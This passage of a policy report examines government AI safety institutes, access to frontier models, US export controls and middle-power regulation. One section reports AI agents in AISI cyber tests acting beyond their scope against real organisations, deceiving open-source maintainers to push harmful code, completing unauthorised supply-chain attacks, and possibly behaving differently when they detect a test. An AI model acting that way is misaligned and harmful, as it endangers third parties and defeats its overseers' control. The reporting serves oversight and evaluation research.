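| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

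*The Zero Energy row for GPT-6 Astra leaves out one run that an infrastructure fault cut short.*

The results on Zero Energy are so lopsided that a dozen runs are plenty to show that the newer models are better at this task. It is harder to say how closely the task resembles a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's own caveats: the network had automated protection but no security staff, an important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the simulated company kept everything on its own premises, which few real companies do. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's admission that a configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended.

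However, the models had to find their own route, whereas AISI had planted one in its earlier ranges. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. An institute that spends five months on a test and sees a model solve it on the first try will soon need another test. A government with a tenth of the budget could hardly build new tests fast enough.

### When the test itself goes wrong

In July 2026, AISI was comparing an old range with a new one. It ran seven models 122 times, with the developers' cyber filters off and with internet access so that the agents could download the tools they needed. In 10 of those runs, agents took the 19 unsanctioned actions mentioned earlier, against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project and deceived its maintainers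 in the attempt. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on somebody being alert.

The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8%), but the rate differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

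These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would do such things elsewhere. Some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed that models with safety training would not need that instruction. But the errors do not explain all the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

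AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of the test environment. The first actions took place on 25 July. Staff noticed on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and shut everything down within an hour. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough. It has since tightened its network controls and begun adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

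The incident also led AISI to build a simulation in which an agent could carry out a similar attack without affecting real systems. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in it before the model's release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. If AISI ran each model equally often, those percentages require at least 48 runs per model. With that many runs, a gap as large as the one between Astra and Sol would occur less than 1% of the time if the two models were equally likely to complete an attack.

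Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to specify that only certain local systems were in scope, complete attacks still happened occasionally.

AISI thinks the main weakness of these results is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation. A model that notices such signs might behave better because it is being tested, or worse because nobody can get hurt. The signs are difficult to hide. In an AISI experiment in April, an agent in a closed environment identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite countermeasures. AISI had switched off OpenAI's normal safeguards, which are meant to block such attacks.

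Testing has another limit that better disguise would not remove. AISI knew which failure to simulate because it had already happened in July. It describes searching for kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown as an urgent and open problem.

### Institutes with less money and less access

Most of the other institutes are far smaller. Canada's institute has about US$7 million a year and divides its work between government priorities and research by outside academics. In 2024, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre as its institute. The centre is part of Nanyang Technological University and opened in 2022 with S$50 million. Japan set up its institute in 2024 within an existing information technology agency.

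The institutes in Singapore and Japan have specialised. Singapore has concentrated on how models behave in different languages and cultures, and in late 2024 it brought together testers from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models. Japan's institute began by publishing a guide to evaluating AI safety and another to red teaming. This work is useful, but it has little to do with mass casualties, and it does not replace testing whether a new model can help someone attack a power grid.

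Access to developers matters as well as money. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and similar to Canada's. It still found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI has the advantage of being in the developers' home country, where it gets early access and OpenAI engineers will explain how the product works. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and Canada would not have received it even with an extra $10 million.

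AISI publishes Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, for free, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that in November 2026 Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. A smaller institute can therefore start with British tools and spend its own money on staff.

A government institute can learn a lot from open-weight models because it can remove the safeguards, retrain the model and repeat tests as often as it likes without asking the developer. In October 2026, for example, AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It found that the filtering worked but that retraining might undo it. Any institute with competent biologists could do a similar study.

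Running the attempts is also cheap, though building a suitable range is expensive. At the prices per attempt given earlier, the forty attempts needed to tell a 30 percent success rate from a 60 percent one would cost about $48 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,840 with GLM-5.2.

Testing open-weight models shows a government what any attacker can already use, which is arguably the most urgent information for its own cyber defences. These tests come too late to help with the strongest closed models, because open-weight models take months to match them. They also give the institute no bargaining power, because a developer cannot remove flaws from weights it has already published.

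When testing closed models that are on public sale, a small institute does best to test what larger institutes do not. One AISI test, of whether chatbots admit to being AI, covers five languages. AISI is unlikely to check whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Quechua, or whether an agent can use the payment system that Peruvian banks share. An attacker anywhere can translate a request into a language in which a safeguard fails, so finding such a failure would also be useful to the developer.

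### Testing without the power to act

Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their twenty jurisdictions lacks the power to act on its findings, and that no jurisdiction outside the European Union requires developers to have their models evaluated. These limits give sceptics reason to question the purpose of testing. For example, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release and found that the model attacked systems it had no permission to access. OpenAI still released the model, with safeguards, and the public learned of the finding only after the release.

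A common argument for government testing is that developers fix the problems testers report. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. OpenAI describes the same exchange with the British and American institutes and credits it with stronger safeguards. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between two model generations, from minutes to several hours.

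The reply is true but incomplete. The safeguards of every system AISI had tested by then still failed eventually, and in 2026 the red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The department was also publicising its own institute. Developers had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards, and nobody knows how much of the improvement they would have made without AISI.

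More importantly, the evidence concerns filter repairs, which cost a company little and spare it embarrassment. Delaying a release for months, or abandoning a model, could lose it customers and its lead over rivals. Voluntary testing works well when the developer would want the repair anyway. If AISI finds a danger that no filter can contain, it can tell the company and the prime minister, but it can't stop the release.

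Some British politicians want AISI to become a regulator. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article from inside the governing party, complains that the government had yet to introduce the binding law on powerful models that its manifesto promised, and proposes that AISI take on the role. Developers currently give the institute models with the filters off, but they might be less open if it could use the results to ban a product.

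A narrower law could require companies to allow testing but leave decisions about release to someone else. This would suit AISI better, and British tests would no longer depend on a company's willingness to cooperate. AISI's access mattered most for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic chose to share. The law would have helped least in that case, because Anthropic was not selling the model to the British public.

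The sceptic's objection also overlooks that parties other than the developer can act on a result. After the Zero Energy tests, the NCSC told British organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as obsolete. The NCSC didn't need a developer's agreement to give this advice, and organisations in other countries, such as a hospital in Lima, can follow it too.

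## Getting access from developers and their home governments

AISI can test closed models because developers share them with it. A government that wants the same access, or just a regular exchange of information, usually starts by signing a memorandum of understanding, a short statement of what each side intends to do. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Britain, Japan, Australia and South Korea each signed at least one with an American developer. In 2026 it became clear that the developer's agreement is not enough, because the American government can stop a company from sharing its models abroad.

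### What memoranda offer

A developer can offer early access to its models, technical findings about how they behave, engineers to help ministries use them, and investment in research or data centres. A government can offer a large market, help securing electricity and building sites, and testers whose findings improve the product. Public contracts are a consideration in most of these talks, although the agreements are worded to keep them separate.

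Some memoranda have little to do with safety. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) describes one that covers the use of Cohere's tools in the public service and Canada's capacity to export AI. BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* describes it as non-binding. Cohere does not develop frontier models, so the agreement could not give Canadian officials early access to the models most likely to cause a catastrophe.

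The UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers both commercial opportunities and safety. OpenAI will look for uses of its models in areas such as justice, defence and education, and may take part in the government's plans for new data centres. On safety, the two sides will work together to understand capabilities and risks, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. The memorandum does not commit OpenAI to setting up that programme.

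Google DeepMind promised more five months later. In the UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to share information about signs that AI progress is speeding up. The agreement runs for 36 months. A separate research agreement, which AISI announced in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, adds shared data and joint publications.

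"Priority technical access" is the firmest promise in any of these texts, but none of them defines it. Google DeepMind could give AISI a model the day before release, with every filter on, and still claim to have kept the promise. The other party to the memorandum is Google LLC of California, not Google DeepMind in London.

Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April 2026. The text (Australian Government, 2026) provides for "technical exchanges" with the country's AI Safety Institute and also covers productivity data, renewable energy, data centres and start-ups. It does not mention early access to models. In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it would share its findings with the Institute, and announced A$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions.

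Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six days after the agreement was signed, and the first Australian advisory still relied mainly on the company's public account. This is a harsh test of such a new agreement, but it shows that signing it changed little at first.

The two Japanese memoranda are narrower. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), the institute and Anthropic will exchange information on methods for evaluating models. The institute and OpenAI will exchange views on evaluation and cyber security and explore further cooperation, according to the institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026). South Korea's memorandum with Anthropic is closer to practical testing. DigitalToday reports that it covers the risks of misuse in Korean, red-teaming of autonomous agents, and information sharing on cyber threats.

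| Agreement | Access to models | Other safety terms | Economic terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | none specified | possible information-sharing programme | data centres, use in government |
| Japan and Anthropic, October 2025 | none specified | exchange on evaluation methods | none specified |
| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "priority technical access" for AISI | joint research, information on capabilities | public services, tools for scientists |
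| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | none specified | technical exchanges | energy, data centres, skills |
| Japan and OpenAI, May 2026 | none specified | exchange of views on evaluation and cyber security | none specified |
| South Korea and Anthropic, June 2026 | none specified | Korean-language tests, red-teaming of agents, threat information | none specified |

*The Japanese rows follow official summaries and the Korean row a press report.*

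The British memoranda are expressly not legally binding, and the Australian one is "not intended to have legal effect". If Google stopped giving AISI its models, British ministers could not sue. Google's memorandum with Britain also states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it bids for government work, and Australia's has a similar clause. These clauses make sense because public purchasing has to be open to competitors, but they mean a minister can't openly trade a contract for early access.

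Reputation and commercial interest still give developers reasons to cooperate. Anthropic had just opened an office in South Korea when it signed there, and its representative called the country one of its most important markets in Asia-Pacific. A company will probably keep a promise that is easy to keep and pleases a good customer. The Australian text also allows for separate arrangements, so the parties could write a contract that specifies models, delivery dates and a notice period. Even with such a contract, an American company would have to obey a US government order to stop providing access.

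### Access through Project Glasswing

The most important access of 2026 came through a developer's own programme, Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In April, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and offered it to about 50 organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their software. Most of the organisations were American, according to the Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*.

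On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, as well as suppliers whose code many others depend on. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

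Each new organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company did not let governments allocate the places, though it had worked with the American government for several weeks on the expansion.

The Hindustan Times, citing the Financial Times, lists Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India and eight European countries among those that gained access. NATO and the EU's cyber security agency also gained access. Global News (2026) reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, confirmed to reporters that his government had joined. India is the only country named that is not rich. Anthropic said it wanted to expand access much more widely later, and pointed out that most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to other countries.

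A hospital in Lima does benefit indirectly when a supplier repairs a flaw in software that hospitals use everywhere, provided that the hospital installs the update. But a private company in San Francisco was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to protect first, and a government left off the list had no way to appeal.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards. It offered Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted, only to Glasswing partners as an upgrade.

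Three days later, the American government sent the company an export-control directive ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. Its older models stayed available, so foreign Glasswing partners may still have been able to use Mythos Preview.

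*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review, 2026) calls the order to Anthropic the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had applied to chips and chipmaking tools. A chip embargo takes months to weaken a country's AI industry, but on the day it received the order, Anthropic disabled a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

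The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a predecessor of the Chinese Kimi K3. If that is right, the order denied allies a capability they could have got from a Chinese company.

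Anthropic was arguing its own case, and it says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Some officials may have had other reasons. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions an anonymous claim that officials feared a group linked to China would exploit the weakness. Earlier in the year, the administration had also quarrelled with Anthropic over its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Foreign governments could not know how much any of this influenced the decision, and they had no part in the talks that followed.

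Access returned to Americans first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). About 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after a 19-day absence.

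After the legal ban ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government before giving Mythos 5 to its other partners at home and abroad. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so at least one foreign body had received it.

AISI had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but this did not keep the model available in Britain. American officials decided to cut it off and set the terms for restoring it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported.

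### Voluntary testing in the United States

On 2 June, ten days before the export-control order, the American government issued a gentler executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It relies on voluntary testing before release and sets up a clearinghouse in which federal agencies pool information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it worked closely with officials while they developed this approach.

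At the end of June, for example, Anthropic pledged to give designated American agencies early access to any new model that significantly advances capabilities that matter for national security, and to the model's safeguards. The agencies can test the model with Anthropic's technical staff before its broad release. The company also pledged to tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards, send them its reports on malicious users before publication, and provide computing power for government research.

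This is a much better offer than Australia or Japan received. Anthropic made no matching pledge to foreign governments, though it hoped the arrangement might provide "the beginnings of a template" for global coordination.

The pledges are legally voluntary, but Anthropic made them as it was regaining its most important product. The Next Web reports that it agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity in exchange for the end of the licence requirement. After that, any developer would hesitate to refuse an informal request from Washington. OpenAI had already received such a request, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

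### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but only to approved American organisations. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried that American companies were becoming protectionist. In August, the Cabinet Office had reportedly ordered an urgent assessment of the risks to Britain of losing access to leading models.

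At first nobody outside the talks could tell who had refused access. According to a Financial Times report summarised in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, some British officials suspected, without proof, that the American administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He also pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

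Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article appeared in Business Standard. As far as anyone has reported, the request had no legal order behind it.

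A senior American official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That seems to conflict with AISI's early test of Astra, unless American testers had finished testing it first. The policy may also have been newer, or applied less consistently, than the official suggested.

On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The White House had changed its mind after he lobbied it, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

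Narayan's statement settled less than the headlines suggested. The Indian Express notes that he didn't list all the models involved. The one he named, Gemini 4 Argon, comes from Google, which had promised Britain priority access in writing, while Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's later tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that its work with OpenAI continued. It is less clear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, for which the gap was already longer than the 17 days mentioned earlier.

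Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On the same occasion, he argued that Britain should develop more technology of its own.

### Who should see a model first

When a model is very good at finding software flaws, American officials want to test it and secure their own systems before it goes to partners. They argue that anyone who has the model can use it to find flaws in the software that American hospitals, banks and armed forces already run. Each extra holder is also another place from which someone could steal the model or leak its findings. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that in June the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the export-control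 order on national security grounds. The order had just cut off foreign partners, but her post listed "international partners and allies" among those the policy protected.

An American official could also cite AISI's accident in July, when agents in its tests acted against real organisations. The accident would be a fair reason to ask AISI for tighter controls, but it is a weaker reason to prefer American testers, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month.

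Allies reply that attackers will not wait for an American review before attacking Europe or Asia. Allied countries often run the same software as American companies, and an American developer's agents can reach their systems directly. In the week of the dispute, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. The European Commission had responded to the June order by calling security a shared problem and warning against discrimination between partners.

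The earlier estimate of 99 days' usable warning gives an idea of what a delay could cost. A company that updates its industrial control systems every 91 days was certain of one scheduled update in that period:

99 days − 91 days = 8 days to spare

If an American review had delayed the British tests, and therefore the Australian advisory, by more than eight days, the company could have missed its chance.

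However, Australia's basic advice hardly changed after its first advisory, so organisations may not have needed the test results before they could act. Delay does the most harm when a new model can do something that makes the old advice wrong, and officials can't know whether it can until somebody has tested the model.

The American objection therefore seems stronger against wide distribution than against testing. A powerful hacking model might leak from far more places if it is given to 150 organisations than if it is given to one allied institute, which may also find a weakness that the American testers missed. The two countries can also work in parallel. Before the launch of Fable 5, the American government and AISI both attacked its safeguards, and Anthropic used the results from each.

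### Testing and defence need different kinds of access

Access for testing gives a small team a model before release, and the team may finish its work in a few weeks. Access for defence lets a cyber agency, bank or water company use the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems. Many organisations need access for defence, and they need it for as long as they keep changing their software.

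A state can have access to a model for cyber defence without having access for safety testing, or the reverse. Canada joined Glasswing in June but had not received Mythos Preview for safety testing in April. Canadian officials could use the model to search their own systems, but they still depended mainly on British and American testers for an independent judgement of its dangers. Japan similarly received Mythos for cyber defence, but its institute's memorandum with Anthropic covers only the exchange of methods and information.

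By contrast, Britain's early test of GPT-6 Astra gave British hospitals no right to use the model with its safeguards off.

Governments should specify which kind of access they want, since neither the "technical exchanges" in the Australian memorandum nor the "priority technical access" in the British one would let a water company use a defensive model. Defensive access can also be limited to the first few companies. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* reports that Japan counts 15 industries as critical infrastructure, but that the government had not disclosed whether any company outside finance could use the model. A former digital minister, Masaaki Taira, urged the government to consider how to extend the coverage.

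Losing each kind of access also does different damage. If a testing institute loses access, its government has to rely on the developer or on another country's tests, which may be enough for general advice. But a power company that loses a model halfway through a search of its software can't learn where the remaining flaws are from anyone else's published report.

Peru was not among the countries named in June, and Glasswing partners elsewhere have little reason to search the payment system that only Peruvian banks share.

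## Domestic law and its reach over foreign developers

Peru can set rules for any company that sells AI to Peruvians, though it can't make Anthropic put it on a list of partners. A company that breaks those rules can lose money or its right to sell in the country, not just the some goodwill it would lose by breaking a memorandum. The strength of that threat depends on how much the company earns and owns there.

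### How a state can bind a company based abroad

A state can regulate foreign developers most directly by setting conditions on market entry. It can require a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities before offering it to local customers, wherever the company trained it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market (Mondaq, *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*).

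Some laws also make foreign companies appoint a local representative so that officials have someone to contact. According to the US International Trade Administration, the Korean Act can require one if a company's total revenue in the previous year reached 1 trillion won (about $662 million), its revenue from AI services reached 10 billion won, or it averaged a million Korean users a day. OpenAI and Google are among the companies affected, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

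The think tank ITIF objects to these thresholds in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). ITIF would apply stricter oversight only to "high-impact" systems, whatever the company's size or nationality. A small company can indeed release a dangerous model. But according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), Korean law defines high-impact AI by its use in areas such as health care, energy supply and loan decisions. ITIF's test could therefore miss a general model that helps someone make a pathogen.

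A state can also regulate the local organisations that use a foreign model. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates expects licensed banks to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cyber security every year. A supplier that refuses to cooperate may lose the bank as a customer. This is only guidance, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that banks risk losing their licences if they ignore it. The method is quick because the regulator already supervises the banks, but it covers only banks.

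Governments can also influence foreign developers through public purchasing. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires ministries to check a generative AI system before using it and again after a major model update. South Korean agencies must give priority to products that have been assessed for their effect on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. Neither rule affects a company that doesn't sell to the government.

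Liability law makes companies pay for harm or removes a legal protection. For example, under India's 2026 rules, online platforms that fail to act on certain unlawful material lose their "safe harbour", which shields them from liability for what users post. Liability is a weak tool against catastrophe because the damage could far exceed the developer's assets. A company that $20 billion in claims would bankrupt has no more financial reason to prevent a $200 billion loss than a $20 billion one.

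Fines have a similar limit. American courts generally don't enforce fines imposed by foreign governments, so a state can count only on what the company has within reach and what it hopes to earn there:

largest cost a state can impose ≈ assets within reach + expected future profit in that market

Suppose a developer has no office in a small country, makes a profit of $3 million a year there and expects to stay for ten years. Ignoring interest, leaving would cost it

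0 + 10 × $3 million = $30 million

If the country requires a safety measure that costs $40 million, or imposes a $50 million fine, the company is better off leaving, though it would pay either amount to stay in a market a thousand times as profitable.

The company's departure would also hurt the country, whose hospitals and cyber-defence agency would lose the model. Governments already worry about losing access. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that in August 2026 South Korea's new AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, cited the American order against Mythos 5 and warned that such controls could return at any time. A minister who shares that worry will hesitate to order a model off the market.

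A government can block a service even if the company has no local assets. From April 2027, South Korea's culture minister will be able to tell internet companies to restrict a foreign video game whose publisher ignores certain orders, according to Yulchon's *Korea Tightens Video Game Local Representative Regulations And Enforcement* (2026). Blocking could also cut off access to a closed AI model, although some users would find ways around it. It would have little effect on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

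### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

In an August 2026 working paper that is still open for comments, Schwab and colleagues identified 101 documents on general-purpose AI in twenty middle-power jurisdictions, including laws, guidance, national strategies and bills. They searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a narrower class such as generative AI, or contained provisions on risks specific to such models. They left out defence and national security, where many rules are secret.

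The researchers then divided the documents into provisions, usually one per section, and assigned each to one or more of four areas.

| Area | What counts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | A duty to assess possible harm to a whole sector or society | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to share the result with a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | A duty to test a model or system, or check claims about it | 136 provisions, of which 6 are binding |
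| Prohibitions and monitoring | A ban, or a duty to detect breaches | 127 bans: 90 on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes |
| Serious incident reporting | A duty to notify someone after grave harm | 27 provisions; ten jurisdictions have none of their own |

When the researchers completed a search in one of these areas and found nothing, they recorded a "confirmed absence". If they couldn't complete the search, they marked the coverage as uncertain and looked further. This distinguishes countries that have no rule from countries that nobody has checked, though a better search might still find something. The dataset has 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. A language model proposed the coding for 471 of these 587 records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

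Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. The EU has 26 binding provisions and Brazil has 18, together more than half of all binding provisions. Britain has 12, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. South Africa has no relevant provisions, and Chile and Nigeria have one bill each.

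The bans mostly cover harms that were already illegal, such as manipulation and the abuse of children. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. For catastrophic risk, this may be a more important result than the 22 percent, which depends heavily on how the researchers counted:

85 binding provisions / 382 provisions ≈ 22%

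85 binding provisions / 587 records, including absences ≈ 14%

The higher figure describes the rules that exist, and the lower one also reflects the gaps. Neither measures how strict the rules are, so one strict duty on every developer would count the same as one narrow duty on a court. If governments published another 100 sections of guidance, the share would fall from 22 to 18 percent without any law changing.

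The legal form of a rule can also be misleading. The researchers class 55 provisions as "enforceable soft law", meaning recommendations from a body that has enforcement powers. Adding those to the binding ones gives

(85 + 55) / 382 ≈ 37%

Japan has no binding provisions in the dataset, but an expert told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The EU, on the other hand, looks more complete than it might under a neutral framework, because the researchers based their four areas partly on the EU AI Act.

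The number of jurisdictions is also uncertain. The summary gives sixteen with provisions in at least three areas, but the conclusion gives fifteen. The table of results gives sixteen if Germany is credited for EU law and fifteen if it isn't. The table also lists an evaluation provision for Taiwan that, according to the text, does not exist. Removing it would lower each count by one.

The paper is similarly inconsistent in claiming that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, because elsewhere it counts Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a requirement. The official English contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026) gives that article's title as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". That sounds like help for companies that want certification, so the paper's first claim is probably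 right. Article 32 does require some developers to assess risks, but assessing a risk is not the same as testing the model for it.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU AI Act sets rules for all general-purpose AI models and adds duties for developers of models that carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total, according to European Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

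By the earlier estimates, Kimi K3 is above the line and Mistral Large 4 is just below it. But the estimate for Large 4 assumed 30 trillion training tokens, and at the lower parameter count the model would reach the line with

10^25 / (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

An outsider can't tell whether a model was trained on 30 trillion tokens or 34 trillion, and later training stages count as well. The Commission therefore has to rely on what developers declare or find a way to check it. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses how hard it is to verify declared and undeclared training runs.

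Article 55 gives developers in the systemic-risk group four main duties. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office; and protect their models against theft and tampering. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The Act doesn't spell out how to carry out these duties. A voluntary code of practice does, and it lists the risks to consider, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but Schwab and colleagues point out that signing it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, still has to meet the Act's duties.

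Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but those with models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. If the AI Office suspected that a new American model could help someone make a pathogen, it could ask the developer for its test results. If the response was inadequate, the office could evaluate the model itself or hire experts to evaluate it. The Commission could then require safeguards, restrict sales or order the company to withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to give access to the model.

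There is little public sign so far that the Commission has used these powers against a developer, and its visible work has been preparatory. The AI Office has sought outside technical help in five areas of systemic risk, and METR, an American research group that evaluates models, has a contract to help it assess loss of control. The Commission has also promised to fund EU evaluation capacity by 2027. Schwab and colleagues cite a warning that the office has too few resources and may leave companies to decide what compliance means.

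In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that more resources would be enough. He thinks the code's safety chapter is effective, but expects a developer to call on the American government as soon as a rule becomes burdensome. European politicians who fear retaliation might then give way.

Nothing has tested this prediction yet. If the Commission goes a year without a public dispute, that may be because companies are complying, or because it is asking only for things they don't mind doing. A demand that delayed a major American release would test the prediction.

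### South Korea's law and Brazil's bill

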